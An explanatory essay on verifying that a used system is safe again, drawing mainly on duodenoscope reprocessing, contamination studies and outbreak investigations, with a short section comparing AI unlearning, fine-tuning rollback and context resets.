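# Verifying that a system has been returned to a safe state after use

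## What must be shown before a used system is called safe again

Some systems carry hazards from one use into the next. A surgical instrument comes out of a patient with blood and bacteria on it. An AI model may come out of training able to give instructions for making a weapon, or may still have one client's documents in its memory after a day's work. Whoever runs such a system must remove the hazard before the next use and then verify that the system is safe. The residual hazard is whatever danger remains after the removal step, and verification means showing that it is absent or small enough to accept.

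Medicine has worked on this problem far longer than the AI field has, and it keeps better records of its failures. The best-documented failure involves the duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile and pancreatic ducts. Duodenoscopes have carried drug-resistant bacteria from patient to patient in hospitals where staff had cleaned them as the manufacturer instructed.

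### One duodenoscope, from patient to patient

A duodenoscope is a lighted tube that runs through the throat and stomach into the top of the small intestine. Doctors in the United States use it in more than 500,000 procedures a year, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's web page *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*. The tip holds a camera and the elevator, a small lever that the doctor raises to steer a wire or other tool sideways into the bile duct. The elevator sits in a recess, and its moving parts leave crevices too fine for a brush. Narrow channels run the length of the tube. Rutala, Kanamori and colleagues (2019) report in *What's new in reprocessing endoscopes* that the channels of a gastrointestinal endoscope may hold between ten million and ten billion gut microorganisms after a procedure.

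Hospitals sterilize most surgical steel with steam, but the heat would ruin a duodenoscope. They rely instead on reprocessing, which consists of washing, chemical disinfection, drying and storage. *Essential Elements of a Reprocessing Program for Flexible Endoscopes*, from HICPAC, a committee that advises the US government on infection control, reduces the process to seven steps. *A narrative review on current duodenoscope reprocessing techniques and novel developments* (Heuvelmans, Wunderink and colleagues, 2021) describes how it is done for duodenoscopes.

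Cleaning starts at the bedside as soon as the procedure ends. A staff member wipes down the tube with an enzymatic solution, flushes the channels with detergent and removes the detachable parts. Delay gives bacteria time to form a biofilm, a layer of cells in a matrix they produce, which protects them from cleaning and disinfectants. In the reprocessing room, a technician then tests the instrument for leaks, because a hole lets fluid and debris into places that brushes and disinfectant can't reach.

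Manual cleaning comes next, and HICPAC calls it the most critical step, because leftover organic matter weakens the disinfectant that follows. The technician submerges the duodenoscope in detergent, flushes and brushes the channels, and cleans the valves and the elevator. In a notice reminding hospitals to follow the instructions, FDA tells staff to clean the elevator by hand even when a machine will do the disinfecting. It also tells them to raise and lower the elevator to brush both sides, and to start again if they see any soil in the recess. Manual cleaning takes at least 20 minutes if the technician follows the manufacturer's instructions (Alfa, 2026, *Comprehensive Review of How Endoscope Channel Biofilm Differs from Hydrated and Dry*).

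After a rinse and an inspection, the duodenoscope usually goes into an automated reprocessor, which immerses it and pumps a chemical such as glutaraldehyde or peracetic acid through the channels. This high-level disinfection kills all microorganisms except small numbers of bacterial spores, the dormant and very tough form that some bacteria take. The instrument then has to dry, because survivors multiply in leftover water. Heuvelmans and colleagues write that ten minutes of drying is enough if the next patient comes within three or four hours; longer storage needs continued drying. The duodenoscope goes into a cabinet, often hanging uncoiled, and someone records the steps, the instrument and the patient so that the hospital can trace people if a fault is discovered later.

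### Why hospitals disinfect it and do not sterilise it

How clean an instrument must be depends on which part of the body it touches. Earle Spaulding worked out the scheme more than fifty years ago, and hospitals still use it. Shenoy, Weber and colleagues restated it in April 2025 in *Multisociety guidance for sterilization and high-level disinfection*. A critical device enters sterile tissue or the bloodstream, and staff should sterilise it between patients. A semi-critical device touches mucous membranes or broken skin and needs either sterilisation or high-level disinfection. A non-critical device, such as a blood pressure cuff, touches only intact skin, and low-level disinfection is enough.

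The duodenoscope counts as semi-critical because it touches the lining of the gut. *A Rational Approach to Disinfection and Sterilization* (2008), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains that intact mucous membranes generally resist infection by common bacterial spores but not by other organisms, so a few spores may remain on the device but no other organisms may. Sterilisation is a stricter standard that allows only a stated, very small probability, commonly one in a million, that any organism has survived.

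There are also practical obstacles to sterilising duodenoscopes after every patient. Ethylene oxide gas can sterilise one at about 50 °C, but Heuvelmans and colleagues put the cycle at roughly 13 hours, including twelve to air the gas out of the plastic. A hospital that used this method after every patient would therefore need many more duodenoscopes. The gas is also flammable and carcinogenic.

Rutala and colleagues dispute this classification. They argue that a duodenoscope should count as critical because it gives access to the bile ducts, which are normally sterile, and they would amend Spaulding's definition to cover objects that enter sterile tissue "directly or indirectly". (Rutala discloses consulting for Advanced Sterilization Products.) *Flexible Endoscopy*, a guideline from the world federation of hospital sterilisation societies (WFHSS), adds that the procedure did not exist when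 Spaulding proposed the scheme, and that opinions still differ on whether the endoscope itself is critical. The 2025 guidance, which Rutala co-wrote, moves partway towards sterilisation by saying that hospitals should begin planning a move to it for high-risk devices once the technology has proved effective in clinical use and the manufacturer's instructions include it.

Part of this dispute is about what "safe" means rather than how well anyone cleans. Two hospitals could have identical duodenoscopes with the same traces of spores and disagree about whether they are ready for use.

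### Three claims that sound alike

When a patient asks whether a duodenoscope is clean, the hospital could answer that staff followed the cleaning procedure, that the procedure works, or that this particular instrument carries nothing dangerous. People confuse these answers, but each requires different evidence.

Checklists, direct observation, machine logs and measurements of the disinfectant's concentration, temperature and exposure time are evidence of whether staff followed the procedure. Staff often fail to do even that. Rutala and colleagues cite data in which staff who reprocessed endoscopes manually completed every step 1.4% of the time. Kenters, Tartari and colleagues (2018) surveyed facilities in 39 countries for *Worldwide practices on flexible endoscope reprocessing* and found that 82% had a written procedure, but only 57% said they routinely carried out the drying step.

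The manufacturer must show in advance, under worst-case conditions, that the procedure works. This is called procedure validation. Hospitals mostly take it on trust, since few have the equipment or staff to repeat it. If the validated method never reaches a crevice under the elevator, the crevice will stay dirty every time, even when staff follow the method perfectly. Alfa criticizes validation for this kind of gap, arguing that manufacturers test disinfection against free-floating microbes and not against the biofilm that builds up over months of real use.

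Showing that a particular instrument is clean requires an item check, in which someone samples that instrument after reprocessing and tries to grow any microbes left on it. Okamoto, Sczaniecka and colleagues did this for duodenoscopes at 16 US sites with no outbreak under way, in *A prospective, multicenter, clinical study of duodenoscope contamination after reprocessing* (2022). Trained staff flushed and brushed the channel and the elevator recess, swabbed the tip and sent the samples to a laboratory. Of 1,709 samples, 91 (5.3%) grew at least one colony of a high-concern organism, meaning one often associated with disease.

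In the same study, reviewers examined the reprocessing behind 94 contaminated samples and identified a lapse in 26. They recorded none for the other 68. Some of the contamination may have occurred after reprocessing, during sampling, because the reviewers also found improper sampling in 42 of the 101 cases they examined for that. Still, these figures make it hard to treat a completed checklist as proof that an instrument is clean.

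Yet hospitals usually release duodenoscopes based on the checklist and the manufacturer's validation. Only 9% of the facilities that answered Kenters and colleagues cultured every endoscope, and Shenoy and colleagues make no recommendation for routine culturing because it takes a lot of resources and nobody has shown that it reduces transmission. So for most patients, the hospital only infers that the instrument is clean. That inference may be a good one, but it depends on both of the other claims being true and on the instrument having no hidden damage.

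### Three kinds of removal in AI systems

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn incoming text into outgoing text. Training sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict text and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Nobody writes facts into the weights one at a time, and in general nobody can identify which numbers hold a particular fact. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, and it changes the weights again. Context is the text available to the model while it works, such as instructions, the conversation so far, and documents. It affects the output without changing the weights.

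Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Suppose a developer discovers that the training text included several hundred papers on making a virus spread more easily. Those papers are the forget set, and the data whose influence the developer wants to keep is the retain set. Deleting the papers from the archive doesn't change the trained model, and training a new one from scratch may cost too much, so the developer adjusts the existing weights to weaken the papers' influence. That influence is "removed" when the model behaves like one never trained on the forget set, so tests of unlearning need such a model for comparison. If the model declines to describe the virus but still contains the information needed to do so, that information is suppressed rather than removed, and the hazard remains.

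A fine-tuning rollback returns a model to its state before a particular round of fine-tuning. For example, a bank might fine-tune a general model on transcripts of its phone calls and then find that the new version gives reckless investment advice. If the bank kept a copy of the old weights, it can load that copy and compare it with the original number by number, and "removed" means that the two match. If it kept no copy, or wants to keep something useful from the fine-tuning, it has to train the model back towards its old behaviour. The weights will then not match, so "removed" can only mean that the model acts as the old one would have, including in situations that nobody at the bank has thought to test.

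A context reset clears the text, memory and working files that an AI system has accumulated before it starts the next task. For example, an AI assistant might draft a contract for one company in the morning and for its competitor in the afternoon. In between, the operator closes the session, empties the stored notes and deletes the drafts. The morning's material has been removed if none of it can influence or appear in the afternoon's work. If no one has trained the model in the meantime, its weights haven't changed, and the operator needs to know every place where the morning's text might have ended up, which may include places the operator hasn't thought of.

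Of these, unlearning is the closest to scrubbing a duodenoscope, because the hazard is inside something the owner wants to keep. Loading saved weights is more like throwing the instrument away and opening a new one. Resetting the context is like replacing a disposable part, which removes contamination only from that part. FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022) reports that a duodenoscope with a disposable component still tested positive for high-concern organisms in 1.1% of samples, compared with 4 to 6% for similar older models.

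The comparison has limits. A bacterium has a location, and a laboratory can count the colonies it forms, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a capability spread through billions of weights. On the other hand, bacteria multiply overnight in a damp channel, whereas a model's stored weights stay the same until someone changes them.

The same three claims apply to unlearning with little change. A log can show that the unlearning program finished, and experiments on other models can show that the method tends to work, but neither shows whether this model has lost the dangerous knowledge.

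### What a clean result is worth

Finding the hazard shows that it is present, unless the test is in error, but a negative result is evidence that the hazard is absent only to the extent that the test would have detected it if it were present.

If ten of 200 reprocessed duodenoscopes carry a dangerous organism and the culture method detects half of such cases, it will flag five and pass 195, five of which are contaminated. A clean culture therefore lowers the risk that a given instrument is contaminated from 5% to about 2.6%. If the method detected 95% of cases, a clean culture would lower the risk to under 0.3%, but the laboratory report would be the same.

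Heuvelmans and colleagues point to outbreaks clearly linked to a duodenoscope in which cultures of that duodenoscope grew nothing, and they suggest that differences in the sensitivity of sampling methods may be the reason. Similarly, a developer might ask an unlearned model fifty questions about the virus and get fifty useless answers. The knowledge might be gone, or the model might have answered if the questions had been in another language or if it had been trained a little further. Testers can find out what a test is able to detect by running it on a positive control, an item known to carry the hazard.

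### The order of work

The first step is to define the safe state. Okamoto and colleagues took their definition from a published protocol, under which a duodenoscope failed if it grew a single colony of a high-concern organism or more than 100 colonies of less worrying ones. In one study that Heuvelmans and colleagues tabulate, 0.4% of duodenoscopes were contaminated if only high-concern organisms counted and 7.7% if any growth did. A team that picks its definition after seeing the results can therefore get nearly any failure rate it likes, and the same is true when the results are a model's test scores.

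Once the definition is fixed, the next step is to validate the removal procedure under the hardest conditions it will meet in use. Validation comes before the item check because sampling a finished instrument or model can't cover everything, so confidence in the unsampled parts has to come from the procedure. The particular item is then checked with a test of known sensitivity.

Last, someone has to decide whether the system can return to use. In the procedure Heuvelmans and colleagues describe, staff reprocess a duodenoscope that fails its culture, culture it again and hold it back until the result is negative, then put it through one more cycle before it returns to use. If the contamination persists, the manufacturer inspects the instrument for internal damage. A developer whose model fails has comparable choices, such as repeating the unlearning, going back to an earlier copy, restricting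 who may use the model, or withdrawing it. Waiting for test results can also delay treatment. The duodenoscopes in the study by Okamoto and colleagues stayed out of use while the laboratory incubated their samples for 72 hours, and a hospital that owns only a few of them has patients who need the procedure sooner.

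## Duodenoscopes that infected patients after being cleaned as instructed

Hospitals have mostly discovered that a duodenoscope was contaminated because it infected patients. A laboratory notices the same unusual bacterium in several people, and someone checks their records and finds that each had an ERCP (endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography, the bile-duct procedure duodenoscopes are designed for). Investigators then watch staff clean the instrument, and they try to grow the bacterium from samples taken from it. In the main outbreaks described here, investigators found little or nothing wrong with the cleaning, and their cultures often missed the bacterium.

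Most of these bacteria were resistant to carbapenems, a class of antibiotics that doctors reserve for infections other drugs can't treat. Many resistant bacteria carry a gene for an enzyme, such as NDM, VIM or OXA-48, that breaks carbapenems down. A rare enzyme helps investigators because patients whose bacteria share it may well have caught the bacteria from the same source.

### Illinois, 2013

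Between March and July 2013, nine patients in northeastern Illinois tested positive for *E. coli* that made NDM. From 2009 through 2012, CDC had confirmed only 27 patients in the United States with NDM-producing bacteria of the same family.

Eight of the nine had been treated at one hospital. *New Delhi Metallo-β-Lactamase–Producing Escherichia coli Associated with Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography* (Frias, Tsai and colleagues, 2014) describes how county, state and federal investigators looked for what the eight had in common. The investigators compared them with 27 other patients, drawn at random from 131 at the hospital who had screened negative. Six of the eight had undergone an ERCP there, against one of the 27, so the odds of a past ERCP were 78 times higher among the patients with the bacterium. The estimate is rough because the groups were so small (the 95% confidence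 interval runs from 6 to more than 999), but even 6 would be a strong association.

The investigators then cultured the duodenoscope that doctors had used on five of the eight patients. Staff had already cleaned it by hand and run it through the disinfecting machine, but the elevator channel still held NDM-producing *E. coli* that was more than 95% similar to the outbreak strain on a DNA fingerprint, along with a resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The investigators reviewed how staff had reprocessed the instrument in the past, watched them do it, and found no lapse.

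The hospital notified 91 ERCP patients who might have been exposed. Fifty came back for a rectal swab, and 23 of them carried the bacterium. In September the hospital replaced machine disinfection with ethylene oxide gas, and the investigators found no new cases among patients exposed to a gas-sterilised duodenoscope. *A Comprehensive Review of Digestive Endoscopy-Associated Infections* gives a later total of 39 cases.

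The Illinois team found a statistical link to the procedure and a matching strain, and it grew the bacterium from a duodenoscope that had just gone through disinfection. Few other investigations have all three kinds of evidence.

### Seattle and Los Angeles

Wendorf and colleagues linked an outbreak of resistant *E. coli* at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle to ERCP. *An update on gastrointestinal endoscopy-associated infections and their contributing factors* (McCafferty, Aghajani and colleagues, 2018), a review of 18 published articles, summarises the investigation. Wendorf's team counted 32 cases, excluding people who had caught the strain secondhand. Their audit showed that the hospital was cleaning its duodenoscopes to a higher standard than the industry's.

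The manufacturer inspected eight of the duodenoscopes and found that seven had at least one critical defect. Three failed the manufacturer's leak test after passing the hospital's, so the hospital had tested for leaks but missed them.

Some of the Seattle strains resisted carbapenems, while others made AmpC, an enzyme that breaks down many other antibiotics. *A Comprehensive Review of Digestive Endoscopy-Associated Infections* reports a death rate of 56% among patients with carbapenem-resistant strains and 9% among those with AmpC strains. People who need an ERCP are often very ill already, so the infections may not have caused all these deaths.

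Humphries and colleagues investigated an outbreak of *K. pneumoniae* at UCLA that infected nine patients, two of whom died. McCafferty and colleagues report that the investigators found no deviation in the cleaning. Their cultures of the endoscopes grew only one or two colonies of a staphylococcus, a different kind of bacterium from the one in the patients. The investigators therefore implicated the duodenoscopes based on which patients had been exposed to them and how closely related the patients' strains were.

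UCLA retired the implicated instruments, bought new ones, sent its duodenoscopes away for gas sterilisation, retested the staff who cleaned them and began weekly observation. It saw no further infections. Because it made these changes at around the same time, it is impossible to tell from the end of the outbreak which one worked.

### Inside the Rotterdam duodenoscope

In 2012 a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that made the enzyme VIM-2 spread among patients at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam. Verfaillie and colleagues traced it to an Olympus duodenoscope, the TJF-Q180V. Its tip had a cap that staff couldn't remove, and a small rubber ring sealed the opening for the wire that moves the elevator.

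McCafferty and colleagues report 30 patients with the strain, 22 of whom got it from the duodenoscope. Kwakman, Rauwers and colleagues (2021), who work at the same hospital, report infections in eight patients in *Investigation of possible transmission of a susceptible microorganism through a contaminated duodenoscope*. The larger figure probably includes people who carried the bacterium without falling ill.

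The staff had followed the cleaning guidelines. Investigators took the tip apart and examined the pieces with an electron microscope. The sealing ring had a rough surface with a brown layer on it. There was sludge behind the glass that covers the light, a crack in the fixed cap, and brown staining on the frame. Verfaillie's team suspected that the ring had not sealed properly. The sludge shows that material had got into parts of the tip that staff had no way of cleaning, but not that the material contained the outbreak strain. The number of cases fell once the hospital stopped using the model.

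The outbreaks in Los Angeles and Berlin involved the same duodenoscope model. This is some evidence that the model is harder to clean than others, but a widely used model will appear in more outbreaks than a rare one even if both are equally hard to clean.

### Negative cultures in Berlin and New Jersey

The Charité hospital in Berlin had an outbreak at almost the same time, which Kola, Piening and colleagues (2015) describe in detail in *An outbreak of carbapenem-resistant OXA-48*. Between early December 2012 and 10 January 2013, five patients on one ward tested positive for carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae*. The hospital isolated them, and no new cases appeared for four weeks. Then five more patients tested positive on three other wards.

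Four of these ten patients, including one from the first ward, had undergone an ERCP with the same duodenoscope, and the investigators found no other link between the wards. They screened 19 of the 22 other patients exposed to the duodenoscope and found two more carriers. In all, they attributed six cases to the duodenoscope and six to ordinary contact on the wards.

Kola and colleagues flushed the duodenoscope's channels with saline and swabbed the ends, but recovered none of the outbreak strain. They give two reasons why this doesn't rule out the duodenoscope as the source. Staff had reprocessed it several times between the suspect procedures and the sampling, and flushing alone may not dislodge bacteria that brushing would. They wanted to brush the channels and culture again, but the hospital had already sent the duodenoscope to the manufacturer for maintenance. The manufacturer found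 defects in the outer layers and the tip's cap, and no new cases appeared after the instrument left the hospital.

A 2022 outbreak in New Jersey involved a gastroscope, which is used to examine the stomach and has no elevator. *Endoscopic Transmission of New Delhi Metallo-β-lactamase Producing Klebsiella pneumoniae Through a Gastroscope* (Yang, Sherman and colleagues, 2023) describes four patients who tested positive for NDM-producing *K. pneumoniae* in March and April. None had travelled. Three had undergone an endoscopy in the two weeks before they fell ill. Investigators identified four instruments that patients had shared and sampled them using FDA's protocols, but the cultures were negative. The hospital audited its reprocessing, and by June it had switched to duodenoscopes with disposable end caps.

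In October, a patient developed an infection with the same bacterium after an endoscopy, and the strain nearly matched one from a patient in March. The same two gastroscopes had been used on both patients. Cultures from both gastroscopes were negative, but one had four recorded repairs between January and August, for buckling or for fluid getting inside. The team screened 49 other patients exposed to that gastroscope, and one carried a closely related strain.

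The evidence linking the infections to the endoscopes came from sequencing the patients' bacteria and comparing the results with the endoscopy schedule. No culture from any instrument supported the link. The hospital began inspecting the endoscopes' channels with a borescope, a thin camera that fits inside them, and moved repairs from an outside company to the manufacturer. Yang and colleagues had seen no more cases by the time of their report.

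### Paris, 2025

The most recent outbreak with a full published investigation began with four patients found within six weeks at a Paris hospital in 2025. They carried NDM-producing *E. coli* that also resisted aztreonam–avibactam and cefiderocol, the drugs that European and American guidelines recommend when carbapenems fail. Faraut Derouin, Souhail and colleagues published the investigation in August 2026 as *Outbreak of aztreonam–avibactam-resistant NDM-5-producing Escherichia coli*.

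Sequencing showed that one of the four had an unrelated strain, and that patient had never had an ERCP at the hospital. The other three shared a strain. They had never been in the same room or on the same ward at the same time, but doctors had used the same duodenoscope on all of them.

The infection control team listed everyone who had undergone an ERCP with that instrument since its last routine microbiological check and found three more cases. Two patients had gone straight from the procedure to other hospitals, which had already grown the strain from their blood. The third returned to the Paris hospital with an infected bile duct, and the strain was in the bile. None of the patients who had gone home replied to the team's letters, so nobody screened them, and there may have been more than six cases.

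The bacteria from these six patients were one clone. Their genomes differed by at most 18 DNA letters, whereas an unrelated French isolate of the same type, from 2016, differed from them by more than 2,100. All six patients had cancer. Four developed bloodstream infections, and one died of the infection. The paper's text describes one of the other two as infected and one as a carrier, but its table lists both as carriers. Faraut Derouin and colleagues think the patient with the infected bile duct was probably the first to contaminate the duodenoscope.

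Investigators watched staff reprocess duodenoscopes, from bedside cleaning to machine disinfection, and saw no deviation from national or manufacturer guidelines. The hospital had withdrawn one duodenoscope as soon as it came under suspicion. The infection control team cultured it on a non-selective medium, on which most bacteria can grow, and found no *E. coli*.

A small number of the dangerous bacteria can be hard to spot among other organisms on such a plate. The laboratory could have used a better test, such as putting the sample in a broth containing a carbapenem, in which only resistant bacteria would multiply. It could also have looked for the NDM gene with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. But the hospital had quickly sent the duodenoscope to its biomedical engineering department, which took it apart and cleaned it before anyone could test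 it again. The Berlin investigators had lost their chance of a better test in much the same way.

Faraut Derouin and colleagues therefore infer the device's role from exposure, and they acknowledge that they have no microbiological evidence for it. The inference is still fairly good, because all six patients had been exposed to the duodenoscope, the team found no carriers of the clone among unexposed patients, and the hospital saw no more cases after withdrawing the device. ERCP patients also share a procedure room, staff and a disinfecting machine, any of which could produce a similar pattern, but we would then expect to find the strain in patients treated with other duodenoscopes too. The negative culture hardly weakens the case, because the method could easily have missed the bacterium.

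### Why resistant strains gave these outbreaks away

The bile ducts are normally sterile and the gut is not, so an ERCP can cause an infection with the patient's own bacteria even if the duodenoscope is sterile. Kwakman and colleagues cite studies in which 0 to 27% of patients had bacteria in their blood after the procedure. None of those studies distinguished the patients' own bacteria from bacteria carried in on the duodenoscope.

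In a 2015 letter to staff of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, the American Society for Microbiology wrote that doctors would attribute an infection with an ordinary strain of *E. coli* to the patient's own gut and investigate no further. The usual antibiotics work and the patient goes home, so the doctor has no reason to look for another source. A strain that makes NDM is more likely to be noticed. The treatment fails and the laboratory has seldom seen anything like it, so two such patients in a month will lead someone to ask questions.

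The published record is consistent with this. Kwakman and colleagues write that most outbreaks reported at the end of the twentieth century involved ordinary gut bacteria and badly cleaned duodenoscopes. Nearly all those reported over roughly the next fifteen years involved multidrug-resistant bacteria, often at hospitals that had strictly followed the instructions. This shift is partly because resistant bacteria became more common over that time.

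Kwakman and colleagues found one of the missing cases by accident. In 2017 and 2018 the Rotterdam hospital cultured its duodenoscopes daily for a research project, without showing staff the results. After the project ended, the researchers noticed that one duodenoscope had repeatedly grown *Enterobacter cloacae*, a common gut bacterium, over three months. They searched the records of patients treated with that duodenoscope and found a man with rectal cancer who had developed a bile-duct infection with the same species 106 days after his ERCP. A sample taken from its elevator the day before his procedure had grown a strain that looked identical to his by DNA fingerprinting.

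Whole-genome sequencing made the match less clear. The two isolates differed at 93 of 3,757 genes, whereas related isolates that the researchers examined differed at fewer than five and unrelated ones at more than 2,000. Kwakman and colleagues call the link plausible, which seems right. His doctors had little chance of making the connection because the infection came months later, he was on a cancer ward, the bacterium was ordinary, and the hospital's monthly surveillance cultures had missed the contamination at least five times.

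Another Dutch hospital, in Groningen, sequences every isolate it finds of a less alarming group of resistant bacteria. In July 2020 it found two closely related strains of *Citrobacter freundii*, one from a child with a bloodstream infection and the other from an adult with a urinary infection. *Uncovering the spread of drug-resistant bacteria through next-generation sequencing based surveillance* reports that both patients had undergone an ERCP with the same duodenoscope in June, nine days apart. Without sequencing, the hospital probably wouldn't have connected the two cases.

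If ordinary bacteria survive cleaning about as often as resistant ones do, the known outbreaks account for only some, perhaps a small share, of the infections spread by duodenoscopes. Nobody can reliably estimate how many others there have been.

### What Congress counted

In January 2015 Senator Patty Murray of Washington State began investigating the outbreaks at Virginia Mason and other hospitals, Infection Control Today reported. Her staff on the Senate health committee, where she was the senior member of the Democratic minority, published their findings a year later as *Preventable Tragedies*. The report linked closed-channel duodenoscopes (those with a sealed elevator-wire channel, as in Rotterdam) to at least 25 incidents between 2012 and spring 2015, in which at least 250 patients worldwide fell ill with resistant infections.

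According to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology, the staff blamed manufacturers for not telling FDA about design defects they knew of, hospitals for reporting injured patients late, and FDA for then failing to review the problem properly and warn the public.

Hospitals in the United States must file a federal report when a device kills or seriously injures a patient. Senator Murray's staff found that at least 16 American hospitals had outbreaks linked to duodenoscopes and that none appeared to have filed properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). One patient, a 55-year-old truck driver, had the procedure in Charlotte, North Carolina, and died in November 2013 after more than eight months of illness, but his hospital never filed a report. Many of the people the staff spoke to at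 hospitals, health departments and manufacturers did not know about the reporting requirement.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* presents an FDA table dated February 2016. The table lists as many as 404 patient infections and 44 further exposures at 41 facilities, 30 of them in the United States. FDA warned that some patients probably appeared more than once and estimated that there were 300 to 350 separate patients.

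The two counts are closer than they look, because FDA's table covers nearly six years, from January 2010 to October 2015, while the Senate figure covers a little over three years and only closed-channel models. Both include only outbreaks that someone noticed and reported. Murray's staff pointed out that the hospitals that reported outbreaks were mostly large research hospitals with the skill to spot a resistant infection, and thought that other hospitals had probably had outbreaks without knowing it. Even 350 patients in six years is a tiny share of the procedures done in that time, but any unreported infections would make the true share larger.

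### The dispute over causes

Murray's Senate staff emphasized a change in design. In older duodenoscopes, the channel for the elevator wire was open, and the people cleaning the device had to flush it. Olympus and Fujifilm later sealed the channel to keep fluid out. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes such a device is supposed to submit a 510(k), an application to show FDA that the new version is as safe and effective as a device already on the market. Neither company submitted one for the closed channel, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Murray's staff wanted clearer rules on when a change needs a new application, and more power for FDA to refuse applications that rely on weak cleaning data.

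If the seal leaks, the change makes matters worse, because bacteria can get in and the cleaning instructions include no way to remove them. Verfaillie's team suspected roughly this in Rotterdam. But the sealed channel can't be the whole explanation, because duodenoscopes were spreading infections in the twentieth century and the New Jersey gastroscope had no elevator.

Manufacturers have tended to emphasise how staff clean the instruments. In October 2025 Olympus wrote to every customer with a later model, the TJF-Q190V. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EVIS EXERA III Duodenovideoscope* (2025) covers 7,023 instruments and gives the reason as "continued reports of positive cultures and infections". Olympus updated its cleaning materials to reduce possible "deviations" by users, reminded hospitals to follow the instructions closely and required them to complete new training.

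Some evidence supports the company. Nine of the 18 articles that McCafferty and colleagues reviewed reported problems with reprocessing. At one hospital, debris remained under the elevator because staff had cleaned the area incorrectly. At another, staff kept refilling bottles of cleaning solution from a larger bottle that had become contaminated. A third reused its cleaning brushes. Several didn't dry their endoscopes properly.

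An audit that finds no deviations from the cleaning instructions also does not prove that staff followed them when the contamination occurred. Investigators usually arrive weeks later, and staff know they are being watched. Investigators in Paris and Illinois saw no deviations, but it would be surprising if a busy department made no mistakes on ordinary days, since staff seldom complete every manual step in studies that check.

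However, many hospitals with outbreaks had no cleaning lapse that anyone could find. McCafferty and colleagues classified seven of the 18 articles they reviewed as involving neither cleaning lapses nor duodenoscope defects. In four of these, the hospital contained the outbreak by switching to ethylene oxide, which suggests that the gas reached bacteria the liquid disinfectant had not. This grouping needs to be treated with caution because it includes Berlin, where the manufacturer did find defects. The review also describes the Illinois duodenoscopes as culture-negative, although Frias and colleagues grew the outbreak strain from one. The Seattle outbreak is also hard for the manufacturers to attribute to poor cleaning, since the hospital was doing more than the instructions required.

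Hospitals and manufacturers disagree partly about what counts as a mistake. In Berlin, staff had to brush the fixed tip by hand and then lock the elevator at 45 degrees before the machine could disinfect it. Kola and colleagues thought the cleaning had sometimes been inadequate, because they grew gut bacteria from another reprocessed duodenoscope, and they blamed the complexity of the tip. A manufacturer could call the same event user error. FDA seems to lean towards the hospitals' view. It lists the cause as "Device Design" in its entry for the October 2025 notice, directly below Olympus's explanation about deviations, although its policy allows it to revise such findings until a recall closes.

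Biofilm is a third explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Kovaleva and colleagues, as summarised by McCafferty and colleagues, described a duodenoscope that kept growing *P. aeruginosa* despite repeated reprocessing. Ethylene oxide seemed to eliminate the bacterium, but it was back four months later, and they found what looked like biofilm in undamaged channels. Qiu and colleagues described a duodenoscope that was still positive after four rounds of reprocessing. Its manufacturer took it apart, looked for biofilm and found none.

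The infections in Seattle, Berlin and New Jersey involved damaged duodenoscopes, and damage could easily combine with the other causes. A crack shelters bacteria, biofilm may form in it, and poor drying lets bacteria that survive cleaning multiply. Damage also divides responsibility further, since a hospital may have kept a worn instrument in use, a repair company may have done bad work, or the hospital's leak test may have passed an instrument that should have failed.

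On the whole, the evidence favours design as the common factor. Cleaning lapses and damage help explain why one hospital had an outbreak and another with the same model did not, but infections kept occurring at hospitals where investigators looked hard for a lapse and found none. The evidence would be stronger if more hospitals had kept the duodenoscope and tested it properly before anyone cleaned or repaired it.

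### Where things stood in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 a widow sued Olympus in a federal court in Washington State over her husband's death, as Martonicz (2026) reported on 7 July in *Can Reusable Duodenoscopes Still Transmit Infections?* Doctors at the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle had performed an ERCP on him on 12 June 2023, and he died on 28 June. The complaint alleges that the TJF-Q190V duodenoscope they used was contaminated with *Enterococcus*, a gut bacterium, in a form resistant to the important antibiotic vancomycin, and that the infection killed him. It also alleges that Olympus knew its duodenoscopes could stay contaminated after correct cleaning and failed to warn doctors and patients.

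These remain allegations, and no court has found Olympus liable. The complaint relies on blood cultures taken before the procedure, which had not shown the bacterium. Those cultures don't rule out the patient's own gut as the source, because a patient can carry enterococci there with none in the blood, and an ERCP can move them into the blood. Martonicz reports no culture of the duodenoscope and no genetic match with another patient, the kind of evidence that settled the question in Illinois.

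FDA has been blocking imports of some Olympus products for violations of its manufacturing quality rules. FDA's *Import Alerts for Certain Olympus Medical Devices Manufactured in Japan* (2025) covered certain bronchoscopes (used in the airways), laparoscopes (abdomen) and ureterorenoscopes (urinary tract), as well as machines that disinfect endoscopes. MedTech Dive reported that Olympus said it would address the concerns promptly and that the products brought in about 1% of its revenue.

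The FDA still had concerns sixteen months later. On 20 October 2026 it issued a longer list, *Import Alert for Certain Olympus Medical Devices Manufactured in Japan* (2026), which added swallowable camera capsules and enteroscopes (instruments for examining the small intestine).

Duodenoscopes are not among the six types of device that FDA names in the October letter, and the model-by-model list from 2025 had none either. The alert does cover the machines hospitals use to disinfect endoscopes. Hospitals that already own the listed machines may keep using them if they have had no problems.

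## Validating a cleaning procedure before relying on it

The hospitals in these outbreaks relied on cleaning instructions that manufacturers have to validate in a laboratory. To do this, an engineer dirties a device on purpose, cleans it exactly as instructed, and measures what remains.

Manufacturers who sell in the United States follow FDA's *Reprocessing Medical Devices in Health Care Settings* (2015), which FDA still lists as its final guidance. Its recommendations are not binding, but they explain how to comply with binding regulations. The current American standard for validating the cleaning step is *Cleaning validation of health care products* (2022), usually called ST98, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). Two related international standards are ISO 17664-1, which covers the processing information a manufacturer must give to users, and ISO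 15883-5, which covers tests of how well washing machines for medical devices clean.

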